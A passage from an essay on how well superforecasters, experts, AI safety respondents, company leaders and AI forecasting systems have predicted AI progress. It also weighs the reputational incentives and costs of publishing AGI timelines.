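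### The 2022 tournament

The most careful comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics answered 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports the results for the 38 questions that the institute could score by mid-2025.

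The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve. Three of the questions were about the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The last column gives the likelihood ratio.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio in favour of experts |
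|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The experts did better on all four. In his bet with Christiano on nearly the same Olympiad question, Yudkowsky gave a probability of 16%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure.

The four questions are not independent, because the same improvement in language models raised all the scores. The evidence in the experts' favour may therefore be closer to the 2 or 4 to 1 that one question provides than to the 65 to 1 or so that comes from multiplying the four ratios.

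The AI experts may also have been more accurate because they were optimistic about a field that then advanced quickly. Climate experts, too, expected faster progress in their field than the superforecasters did, but progress was slow. Both groups overestimated it, the experts by more. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

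Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant, at roughly the 3rd percentile.

Individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but it didn't beat the trend line either. An organisation that wants credit for its forecasts should therefore show that they beat both a trend line and other people's forecasts.

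### Older records

AI researchers haven't always underestimated the pace of progress. In 2016, 352 of them answered a survey about when AI would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked 32 of the milestones about seven years later and concluded that the researchers had overall got the pace "just right".

The underestimates became obvious soon after 2020. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores from Hypermind, a forecasting platform. The forecasters expected AI to score about 13% on the MATH benchmark by mid-2022, and it scored 50%. Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for the following year. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, his forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while Hypermind's superforecasters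 underestimated progress by the widest margin. This second round covered only two benchmarks, which is too few for a detailed ranking.

A 2023 analysis published by Open Philanthropy covered a Metaculus prize tournament in which 69 of 111 questions about AI had resolved. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures. The same forecasters could therefore appear to underestimate or overestimate AI progress, depending on which questions the organisers chose.

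### Forecasts by people worried about AI

None of these studies scored safety researchers as a separate group. The nearest thing is the 2025 edition of the annual AI Digest survey, which Lifland helps to run. The AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and around the start of 2025 they forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest.

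Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. These views are common among safety researchers, but the respondents chose to take part and many probably worked outside AI safety.

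The table compares the median forecast with the outcome. The last column divides the increase the median respondent expected by the increase that occurred, so 100% is a perfect forecast and a lower figure means the median respondent underestimated the increase. The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Share of the increase expected |
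|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |

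The respondents did well. Their forecasts were nearly exact on two benchmarks, predicted too little progress on two and predicted too much on one, which is roughly consistent with having no strong bias in either direction. On Cybench, some respondents wrongly expected companies to avoid reporting high scores for fear of drawing attention to their models' hacking ability.

Respondents were furthest off on revenue. Many expected it to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. Even tripling a better figure of $6.4 billion, though, would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents also overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

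Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate at predicting the next year as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The survey didn't include superforecasters or a sample of the public, so it can't show that people worried about AI forecast better than anyone else. Some individuals who had done relevant work did well. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 model had greatly underestimated the speed of algorithmic progress, came third of the 421 respondents. *2025 in AI predictions* collects dated predictions by named people, one of whom, Jessica Taylor, judged that she had underestimated language models. Such a collection can show how particular people did, but not how the staff of safety organisations did on average.

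### The expert panel and Todd's ranking

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks a standing group for new forecasts every few months. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. Only 63 of the experts were computer scientists, and the rest were economists, industry professionals and policy think tank researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on the early waves, found that the great majority of forecasts were far milder than the warnings from leaders of AI companies.

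A year later, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared some of those forecasts with events. Benjamin Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and had joined the panel in August 2025. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

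Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for every group, but AI reached 53% a year before the deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute's write-up of the panel's answers, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, reported that only the top quarter of superforecasters expected 60% or more on the benchmark's hard problems even by 2030.

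Most panellists expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours. AI reached this level in April. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

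FrontierMath also allows a rough comparison between the LEAP panel and the AI Digest respondents. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest respondents' median forecast for the score at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was correct. More than six months later, most LEAP panellists expected a score below 32% at the end of 2026. The two questions may have counted scores differently, since the AI Digest gave respondents OpenAI's own result for o3. Still, the gap is large, and it is probably the best evidence that people close to AI safety have forecast AI better than a broader panel.

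Forecasters made even larger errors about mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, famous problems worth $1 million each. LEAP's median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters still gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year.

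Todd explains two mistakes in his forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. He also assumed benchmark scores rose in equal steps. When a score is low, progress tends to multiply it, so a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a later rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. He says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards.

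### Company leaders

In his ranking, Todd suggests that someone who heard company leaders say something would happen in six months, and assumed it would take six to 18 months, would have done "pretty well".

But that is a generous way to mark a forecast. If a leader says six months and it takes 18, the forecast was wrong by its own deadline. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent public predictions strictly by their dates. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked only one as correct. Three of the misses came from company leaders: Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk on AI being smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce that year. Prominent predictions are probably bolder than average, though, and five is a tiny sample.

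The two assessments can both be right, because a person can predict things too early every time and still be closer to the truth than someone who expected them to take ten years. But it's unclear how to apply Todd's rule to longer forecasts. AGI "in three years" means three to four years if leaders tend to be up to a year early whatever the deadline, but three to nine if things tend to take up to three times as long as they predict.

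Leaders of AI companies rarely attach probabilities to their predictions, so nobody can compare their Brier scores with those of superforecasters. They have seen unreleased models, and their spending affects how fast AI improves. These advantages, which a safety organisation can't easily copy, may explain some of their accuracy. They also have a commercial reason to sound optimistic, so their roughly correct predictions during a period of rapid growth don't show that they would have noticed a slowdown.

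### Whether the ranking will last

Todd published his comparison in October 2026, when many of the forecasts still had more than two months to run. This can make forecasters seem to have underestimated progress more than they did. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) explains why. When an event can happen at any time before a deadline, a forecast can be proved too pessimistic as soon as the event happens, but it can't be proved too optimistic until the deadline passes.

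Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten events a 50% chance of happening by 2030, and three have happened by the end of 2026. If we score only the settled questions, the events the forecaster called 50% likely happened three times out of three. The paper found a small effect like this on Metaculus. Of the 2,018 events in its sample, 35 had happened before their scheduled dates, and including them raised the apparent frequency of events by about 1.5 percentage points. The distortion could be much larger in Todd's comparison, because early results make up a much larger share of it. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, but he couldn't yet count it as a miss.

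The Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament had a similar problem. It asked for the year of AI's first gold medal, so it would have stayed open if AI had failed in 2025. Excluding it reduces the experts' lead from 65:1 to about 17:1 on the remaining three questions, before any allowance for correlation.

This bias can't explain everything. The tournament's benchmark questions, the AI Digest survey and the panel's forecast for AI use at work all had fixed dates. AI has also already passed some of the panel's end-of-2026 forecasts by such a wide margin that waiting until January will hardly improve the panel's record.

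A harder problem is that nearly all the evidence comes from the years since 2021, when AI progressed quickly and then sped up. A group that always expects fast progress would have scored well in this period whether or not it understood AI. If progress had returned to its older trend in 2025, Todd would probably have found superforecasters near the top and company leaders at the bottom. The climate questions show how badly experts can do when a technology falls short of expectations. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or economic growth by now, and a ranking based on those questions alone might be quite different.

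The AI Digest respondents have a better claim to skill because their errors went in both directions. They overestimated how fast AI's ability to solve software problems and public concern would grow, and underestimated growth in hacking ability and revenue. But they forecast each measure only once, for one year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats which forecasters predict AI best as an open question, and proposes frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. LEAP could answer part of that question sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the institute has begun asking panellists its old questions again, so researchers will be able to see which groups corrected their forecasts after the surprises of 2025 and 2026.

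Superforecasters are still skilled at forecasting in general. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), by Good Judgment, the company that sells their forecasts, covers 16 US Senate races in November 2026. Their average Brier score the day before the vote was 0.086, against 0.101 for the betting market Polymarket, with Alaska still undecided. The company has an interest in this result and 16 races is a small sample, but the result fits the broader evidence. A study of about a million resolved questions on four platforms, summarised in EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), found that crowds were generally well calibrated, with systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. An organisation could sensibly rely on superforecasters for the chance that a bill passes while being much more careful about using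 their forecasts of next year's AI.

### Benchmarks and harm

Even a reliable ranking of forecasters on benchmarks would not show whose warnings to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were no more or less worried than the least accurate.

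Superforecasters gave lower estimates of the risk from AI than experts did, but their supporters can't cite short-term accuracy as a reason to prefer those estimates. Safety researchers also can't claim that the superforecasters' poor forecasts on MATH and MMLU prove them wrong about extinction. Still, those poor forecasts should reduce the confidence of anyone who thought AI was safe mainly because it would remain weak for decades.

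The institute's later project with people who disagreed about AI risk was no more encouraging. The two groups' estimates differed by about 25 percentage points, and they expected that the answer to the most useful short-term question they could find would close only about one point of that gap by 2030.

Few forecasts of harm itself can be scored yet. The AI Digest survey came closest, by asking whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models during 2025. The median respondent gave 60% to a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question could not be resolved.

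Three questions can't show much, and these tested whether respondents could predict a company's judgement of its own products, not whether anyone would come to harm. But the mistake on the biological question is informative. Respondents correctly doubted that models would invent new kinds of threat, but underestimated how much models could help people with only basic training. Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts made a similar mistake in another study. A safety organisation that studies biological misuse might do better on such questions, which are closer to its work than FrontierMath is.

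### AI systems as forecasters

Since 2025, AI has made ordinary forecasts much cheaper. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Alexander describes the usual alternative as a general-purpose model with a program that leads it through a long research process. This system is slower and more expensive than an ordinary chatbot, but anyone can ask it about almost anything without waiting for a tournament.

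AI systems improved at forecasting faster than many people expected. In 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* contrasted the election forecaster Nate Silver's guess that AI would match top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years with the economist Tyler Cowen's guess of one to two years. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continuous test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

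There are two serious criticisms of that result. The first is that the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and has to estimate statistically how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with humans as they performed in 2024, which is a fair point even though the company sells human forecasts. The second criticism is that ForecastBench gives entrants the current betting-market price on some questions. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none had reliably beaten it.

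Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by giving its best human forecasters and AI systems the same live questions. In December, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to distinguish from luck. The humans had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

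Forecasts made by AI systems help least with the questions safety organisations most need answered. These systems share the superforecasters' habit of underestimating AI, a field Alexander calls an "anomaly" because methods that work elsewhere seem to fail there. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute also found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a new law would affect some outcome, and most policy advice depends on such questions. The systems have probably improved since, but the institute is still building a test to measure how much.

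AI can also do some of the clerical work of keeping a forecasting record. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), AI systems wrote and resolved 1,499 forecasting questions. Professional forecasters who reviewed a sample of 149 accepted about three quarters and firmly rejected 8%. When an expert rechecked 100 of the resolutions, four were wrong. At that acceptance rate, an organisation could generate 100 draft questions, discard about 25 and have a researcher check the rest in a little over six hours, at five minutes each.

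A lab now has less reason to spend staff time forecasting elections or interest rates, because a bot can do it almost as well as the best humans for far less money. But both bots and superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, so a lab that adopts their AI forecasts without adjustment will probably plan for slower progress than actually occurs.

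## Reputation, secrecy and other costs of going public

An organisation that thinks it can forecast AI better than superforecasters or bots may still keep its forecasts private. It may expect critics to quote its mistakes for years, or worry that publishing a short timeline will frighten people, speed up a race between AI developers or reveal a company's secrets. Publishing does put its reputation at risk, but staying silent reduces that risk less than people tend to assume. Most of the other worries are plausible, but little evidence supports them.

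### The lose-lose argument

In the 2022 discussion under Jotto999's post, a commenter called lc gave the bluntest version of the reputational worry, calling highly visible AGI timelines "a lose-lose situation" for a well-known safety figure. If the forecast is right, lc argued, everyone will be dead, so being right won't matter. If it is wrong, people who never make predictions will use it to paint the forecaster as a kook, the public will stop listening, and AGI will arrive five years later and kill everyone anyway.

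lc wasn't simply making excuses for Yudkowsky. In another comment, lc was irritated that he criticised Metaculus forecasters without exposing himself to the same scoring, and thought that a public score would matter far more to him than losing a thousand dollars.

Some simple algebra shows what the argument requires. Suppose an organisation believes, correctly, that AGI has probability *p* of arriving by a certain date. If it publishes this forecast, its reputation gains *g* if AGI arrives in time and loses *l* if it doesn't, compared with saying nothing. Publishing pays on average only if

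*pg* > (1 − *p*)*l*.

At *p* = 30%, *g* must be more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times *l*. At 10% it must be more than nine times *l*, and at 70% more than about 0.43 times *l*.

lc in effect sets *g* at zero, and then publishing never pays. This is reasonable for someone who is nearly sure that AGI would kill everyone. If there is a 95% chance that nobody survives to give credit, a 30% forecast is worth publishing only if the credit from any survivors would be about 47 times the loss. But an organisation that puts the chance of extinction at 20% needs a ratio of only 2.9, because people will probably still be around to notice that it was right.

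The loss depends on how the audience treats probabilities. A perfectly calibrated organisation that gives each of ten events a 30% chance should expect about seven of them not to happen, but a critic can still list those seven as failed predictions.

A fair reader would compare the organisation's forecasts with someone else's, such as those of a rival who gave each event 10%. When an event doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio is 90/70, or about 1.3 to 1, in the rival's favour. When one does happen, it is 3 to 1 in the organisation's favour. Measured in bits, the organisation gains 4.4 times as much when an event happens as it loses when one doesn't, and it needs only 2.3 times as much to break even. A forecaster with accurate probabilities can always expect to gain from such a reader, unless the rival gives the same probabilities. The lose-lose argument therefore depends on an audience that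 counts a 30% forecast as a mistake whenever the event doesn't happen.

Such an audience also affects which forecasts get published. If the gain when an event happens equals the loss when it doesn't, publishing is worthwhile only for people who think the event more likely than not. The public then hears from those who give AGI a 90% chance by 2030 but not from those who give it 30%, and may conclude that the whole field is overconfident.

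Some evidence suggests that audiences behave this way. Just after the long negotiation over the Olympiad bet, Christiano said it is easier to throw a mistake in someone's face than to gloat about a win. He thought there was a good chance that the bet would make both him and Yudkowsky look worse. In 2022, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* still cited Yudkowsky's dated predictions from around 2000 against him.

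Yudkowsky's vaguer successes earned him very little credit. One commenter remembered him saying at a party in March 2005 that an AI beating Go champions would be a sign of real progress towards AGI. The commenter counted this as a successful prediction because AI advanced much faster from around the time of AlphaGo. Jotto999 replied that it "tells us essentially nothing", since nobody could score what counts as a sign of real progress. A forecaster who avoids dates and numbers to limit the reputational damage of being wrong therefore also loses most of the credit for being right.

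The commenter swarriner made a good point in reply to lc. Yudkowsky's name was already synonymous with AI doom, so he would look foolish if the danger never appeared, whether or not he had named a year. The inequality should therefore count only the extra loss from publishing. If three quarters of the loss would fall on him anyway, a forecast with a 30% chance of being right is worth publishing once the gain exceeds 0.58 times the full loss. Silence also damages the reputation of someone in his position. According to swarriner, Yudkowsky had built his public image on intellectual transparency, and it was frustrating to see him ask to be taken seriously without being equally open to refutation.

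A forecaster can also choose questions that resolve long before any catastrophe, while people are still alive to give credit for a correct answer. Yudkowsky, for example, won the Olympiad bet after giving the event only a 16% chance. An organisation can point to such forecasts when someone cites a missed date as proof that it understands nothing, though lc's problem remains for the date of AGI itself.

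### How concern for reputation distorts forecasts

An organisation that publishes forecasts may change its numbers to protect its image. Economists have studied this in investment managers and professional forecasters, who also want to seem well informed. Some of their models predict excessive caution, and others predict exaggeration.

Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy one another and ignore useful private information. Copying can be rational for the manager even though it leads to worse investments. In the model, some managers are smart and others are not, and none knows which kind they are. Smart managers tend to see the same evidence, so anyone who disagrees with a colleague looks less likely to be smart.

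The same thing could happen with AI forecasts. Suppose readers think organisations A and B each have a 50% chance of being well informed. All well-informed organisations see the same evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2035, and it points to the right answer 80% of the time. Badly informed ones are in effect tossing a coin. A publishes first. If readers assume that both organisations report what their own evidence suggests, this is what they should think of B once the answer is known:

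| B's forecast | Chance that B is well informed |
|---|---|
| Right, and so was A's | 65% |
| Right, but A's was wrong | 53% |
| Wrong, and so was A's | 46% |
| Wrong, but A's was right | 13% |

Now suppose that B's evidence contradicts A's forecast, and that the two answers seemed equally likely to begin with. B then has no reason to favour either answer. If it copies A, it can expect readers to give it about a 56% chance of being well informed, compared with 33% if it reports its own evidence. So B does better by hiding its evidence, and readers never learn that the evidence was mixed.

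Scharfstein and Stein thought herding required smart managers to see related evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, proved that it usually happens even without this condition. B wants its evidence to appear to have favoured the answer that will probably turn out right, and A's forecast has already influenced B's view of which answer that is. In a long enough sequence of forecasters, someone will ignore their own evidence. If ten safety organisations publish one after another and all say "early 2030s", readers should therefore count this as much less than ten independent opinions.

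The same economists later compared the effects of reputation with those of a contest. In the model of Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, everyone shares some public information and each forecaster also has private evidence. An honest forecast is an average of the two, weighted by how reliable each is. Suppose the public view is that AGI will arrive in 2040, an organisation's private evidence points to 2030, and the two are equally reliable. The model's formulas then give these forecasts:

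| What the forecaster wants | Weight on private evidence | Published date |
|---|---|---|
| To be accurate | 50% | 2035 |
| To look well informed to trusting readers | 25% | mid-2037 |
| To win a contest for the closest forecast | 62% | late 2033 |

AI timelines are more lopsided than the bell curves in the model, so the exact dates are only an illustration.

An organisation that wants to look well informed shades its forecast, because readers can infer its private evidence from the date it publishes. If it expects AGI in 2035 and publishes that date, readers will infer that its evidence pointed to 2030, and it expects them to discover later that this evidence was five years out. It would look better informed if they thought its evidence had pointed to 2035. An organisation with that evidence would honestly publish mid-2037, so this one has an incentive to publish mid-2037 too.

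Forecasters gain from shading their forecasts only while readers don't expect it. Once readers do, forecasters become vague rather than returning to precise, honest forecasts. In the simplest case, they say only whether they expect the event earlier or later than the public does. If the public's view and the private evidence each have a standard deviation of ten years, a reader who hears "earlier" should estimate 2034, and one who hears "later" should estimate 2046. An organisation whose evidence points to 2025 and another whose evidence points to 2038 would both say that AGI is coming sooner than people think. Many people in AI safety talk this way, although the model can't show that reputation is the reason.

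A contest has the opposite effect. If many people forecast and only the closest wins, a forecaster who stays near the public view has to share any prize with many others. Moving away from that view slightly lowers the chance of being right but greatly reduces the number of rivals who would also be right. A forecaster who wants to be remembered for calling the year of AGI has a similar incentive, because journalists and podcasters rarely celebrate someone for a forecast that many others also made.

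Reputation can also make forecasters bolder if they know they are good. Their evidence is better, so their honest forecasts differ more from the public view, and a less able forecaster can imitate them by exaggerating. The model therefore predicts that forecasters will be cautious if they are unsure of their ability and their readers judge them on absolute accuracy, while confident experts and anyone competing for attention will exaggerate.

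Ottaviani and Sørensen found that the evidence from stock analysts mostly points to exaggeration. Recent studies of company earnings forecasts show that analysts put too much weight on their own information, and other research found that older forecasters deviated more from the consensus. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* also argues that people with a high reputation are less likely to herd, because they trust their own information more and a mistake would harm them less. It tests this by comparing analysts who won awards with runners-up of similar ability.

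Nobody has run these tests on AI safety organisations, which differ from stock analysts in at least two ways. Analysts learn whether they were right every few months, while an AGI forecast may take decades to resolve. Safety organisations also want their forecasts to change what governments and companies do. The 2006 model leaves out such motives, but *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) includes bias alongside reputation and contests. A group campaigning for urgent regulation has a reason to forecast AGI by 2030 when it believes 2035, so exaggeration is probably the greater concern with campaigners, and caution with groups that advise officials privately.

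Publishing does not have to cause these distortions. In the 2006 model, forecasters report honestly if the audience commits in advance to judging them only by the size of their errors. An organisation can't make journalists do this, but it can choose a proper scoring rule before it publishes and report its own scores, good or bad.

### "Doomer narratives were wrong"

In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He said doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off" in which the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence, but that the leading models had instead performed about equally well and kept overtaking one another. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the post with approval.

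Sacks named no organisation, forecast or date. His description fits Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate with Hanson, in which one small project outgrows the rest of the world, but it doesn't fit Christiano's view, even though Christiano also takes the danger seriously. In the 2022 discussion, Christiano said that many labs had roughly equally good methods and that nobody had been able to get far ahead, which is nearly the same observation that Sacks used against doomers three years later.

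Organisations that published no forecasts faced this criticism too. MIRI publishes no dates, but people still associate the word "doomer" with it. A published forecast might have helped. People who had named 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI could reply that they had expected no take-off by August 2025, while a group with no date can only answer "not yet", which sounds like an excuse. If those forecasters had given a take-off a 5% chance by then, its absence would be evidence against them of only 1.05 to 1, compared with someone who had ruled it out.

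Forecasts with specific dates attract specific criticism, as *AI 2027* did when newspapers misreported its revised timelines. Withholding dates probably spares an organisation some embarrassing headlines, but critics can still declare that its whole side has lost the argument.

When critics treat AI safety groups as a single camp, one group's mistake also harms the others. If a rash forecast proves wrong, officials may trust every safety group less, including those that published nothing. The group that made the forecast bears only part of the damage, so it has too little reason to be careful. In the LessWrong discussion of *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a participant could see why outsiders think the field expects human-level AI by about 2027 to 2029, since people in AI safety often cite a Metaculus date for "weakly general AI" without stressing how far that is from human-level AI. A more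 cautious group that stays silent does nothing to correct this impression.

Sacks's own claims are hard to score because his post contains no probabilities or deadlines. He called the situation "Goldilocks", said predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself", and added that things could change. He therefore risked very little by writing the post, which supports lc's complaint that people who make no predictions can attack those who do.

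Events since then have been mixed for him:

- **Competition.** Sacks wrote that five major American companies were competing vigorously. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, noted that it wasn't clear which five he meant. By September 2026 Sacks was calling the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report of a Bloomberg interview. But two leaders are still not one, and no single model has left all the others behind, so his main point about take-off has held up so far.
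- **Capability.** He described AI models as needing heavy prompting and constant checking, and AGI as overhyped. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem and learned to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. This makes "overhyped" look premature, although it doesn't disprove his claim that models can't set their own objectives.
- **Jobs.** Lichtenberg cited a survey showing a 140% jump in layoffs in July 2025, with nearly half connected to AI and "technological updates". One month of layoffs is weak evidence, and Todd's later review found that forecasters who expected little effect on employment by late 2026 had been right. Sacks has done reasonably well here.
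- **Danger.** In a 2026 interview reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, Sacks described Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon". In the same interview he said there was very little evidence of imminent catastrophe and compared the alarm about AI to that about climate change.

None of this changed Sacks's general message. In September 2026, *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by 'fear-mongering playbook'* (Rozen, 2026) reported that he blamed public concern on advocacy campaigns and media coverage. He was again criticising a group of people, and he didn't need a missed forecast to do so.

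In the Bloomberg interview, though, Sacks also supported some transparency and auditing standards for AI companies, provided the auditors had no ties to those companies. He had told Fox Business that he was open to evidence of a real problem. A safety organisation that has made specific forecasts might therefore get further with officials like him by pointing to those that came true than by repeating a general warning, although nobody has shown that this works.

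### Harm to thinking and mental health

Yudkowsky gives different reasons for not naming years. He thinks the practice damages people's reasoning, and he worries that any explicit probabilities he gave would be worse than the intuitions behind them. He also says that timelines have not been good for his mental health and that other people seem to cope with them less well.

He supports the claim about reasoning with his own experience, and other evidence is mixed. Being held accountable for accuracy improved people's forecasts in Chang and colleagues' tournament, but nobody gets regular feedback on the date of AGI. Without that feedback, someone who writes down a number could easily become reluctant to change it.

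Elmore's observation that people treat the median year as a deadline is better support for Yudkowsky, because a published year can actually cause this mistake. But it is mainly a reason to avoid publishing a single year, since "10% by 2029, 50% by 2037 and 80% by 2060" is much harder to mistake for a deadline than "2037".

Some people report that shorter AI timelines have harmed their mental health. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, one person described seeking counselling after their timeline shortened by about 20 years in a few months. They compared it to receiving a terminal diagnosis with an uncertain date and few people to share it with, and said that antidepressants had helped. This is serious, but we can't tell from one account how common such distress is, or whether published forecasts cause more of it than general talk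 of extinction does.

The same person had also made decisions based on the new timeline. They still saved for retirement, but they spent more freely, saw more of the people they loved, donated only to work on existential risks and moved their career towards AI. Somebody who believes they may have ten years left might reasonably prefer to know, even if knowing is painful.

Withholding dates also does little for the mental health of people who already hear from the same source that everyone is going to die. Jotto999 complained that Yudkowsky seemed to be catastrophising, which one would not expect in "a message tailored for mental health". A reader who disagreed replied that fearmongering means trying to frighten people when this is unnecessary or unreasonable, and Jotto999 accepted that definition. If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, alarming people may well be justified, but then he can't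 easily argue that a date would be too upsetting to publish. A median forecast of 2037 would even reassure readers who fear that AGI will arrive next year.

### Races and forecasts that change the future

Some people fear that publishing short timelines will speed up AI development. If a safety organisation's warning convinces a government that a rival could have AGI in three years, the government may spend more, drop safety rules and try to build it first.

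The usual example is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by around 2027 and urged the United States to stay ahead of China. The discussion of *Consider chilling out in 2028* mentions criticism of the series for feeding an arms race. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* thought that Aschenbrenner's call to race China was very likely increasing the risk to humanity. Both are opinions, and the second is about his policy recommendation rather than his forecast. Because Aschenbrenner published the two together, his critics can't easily tell which had more effect.

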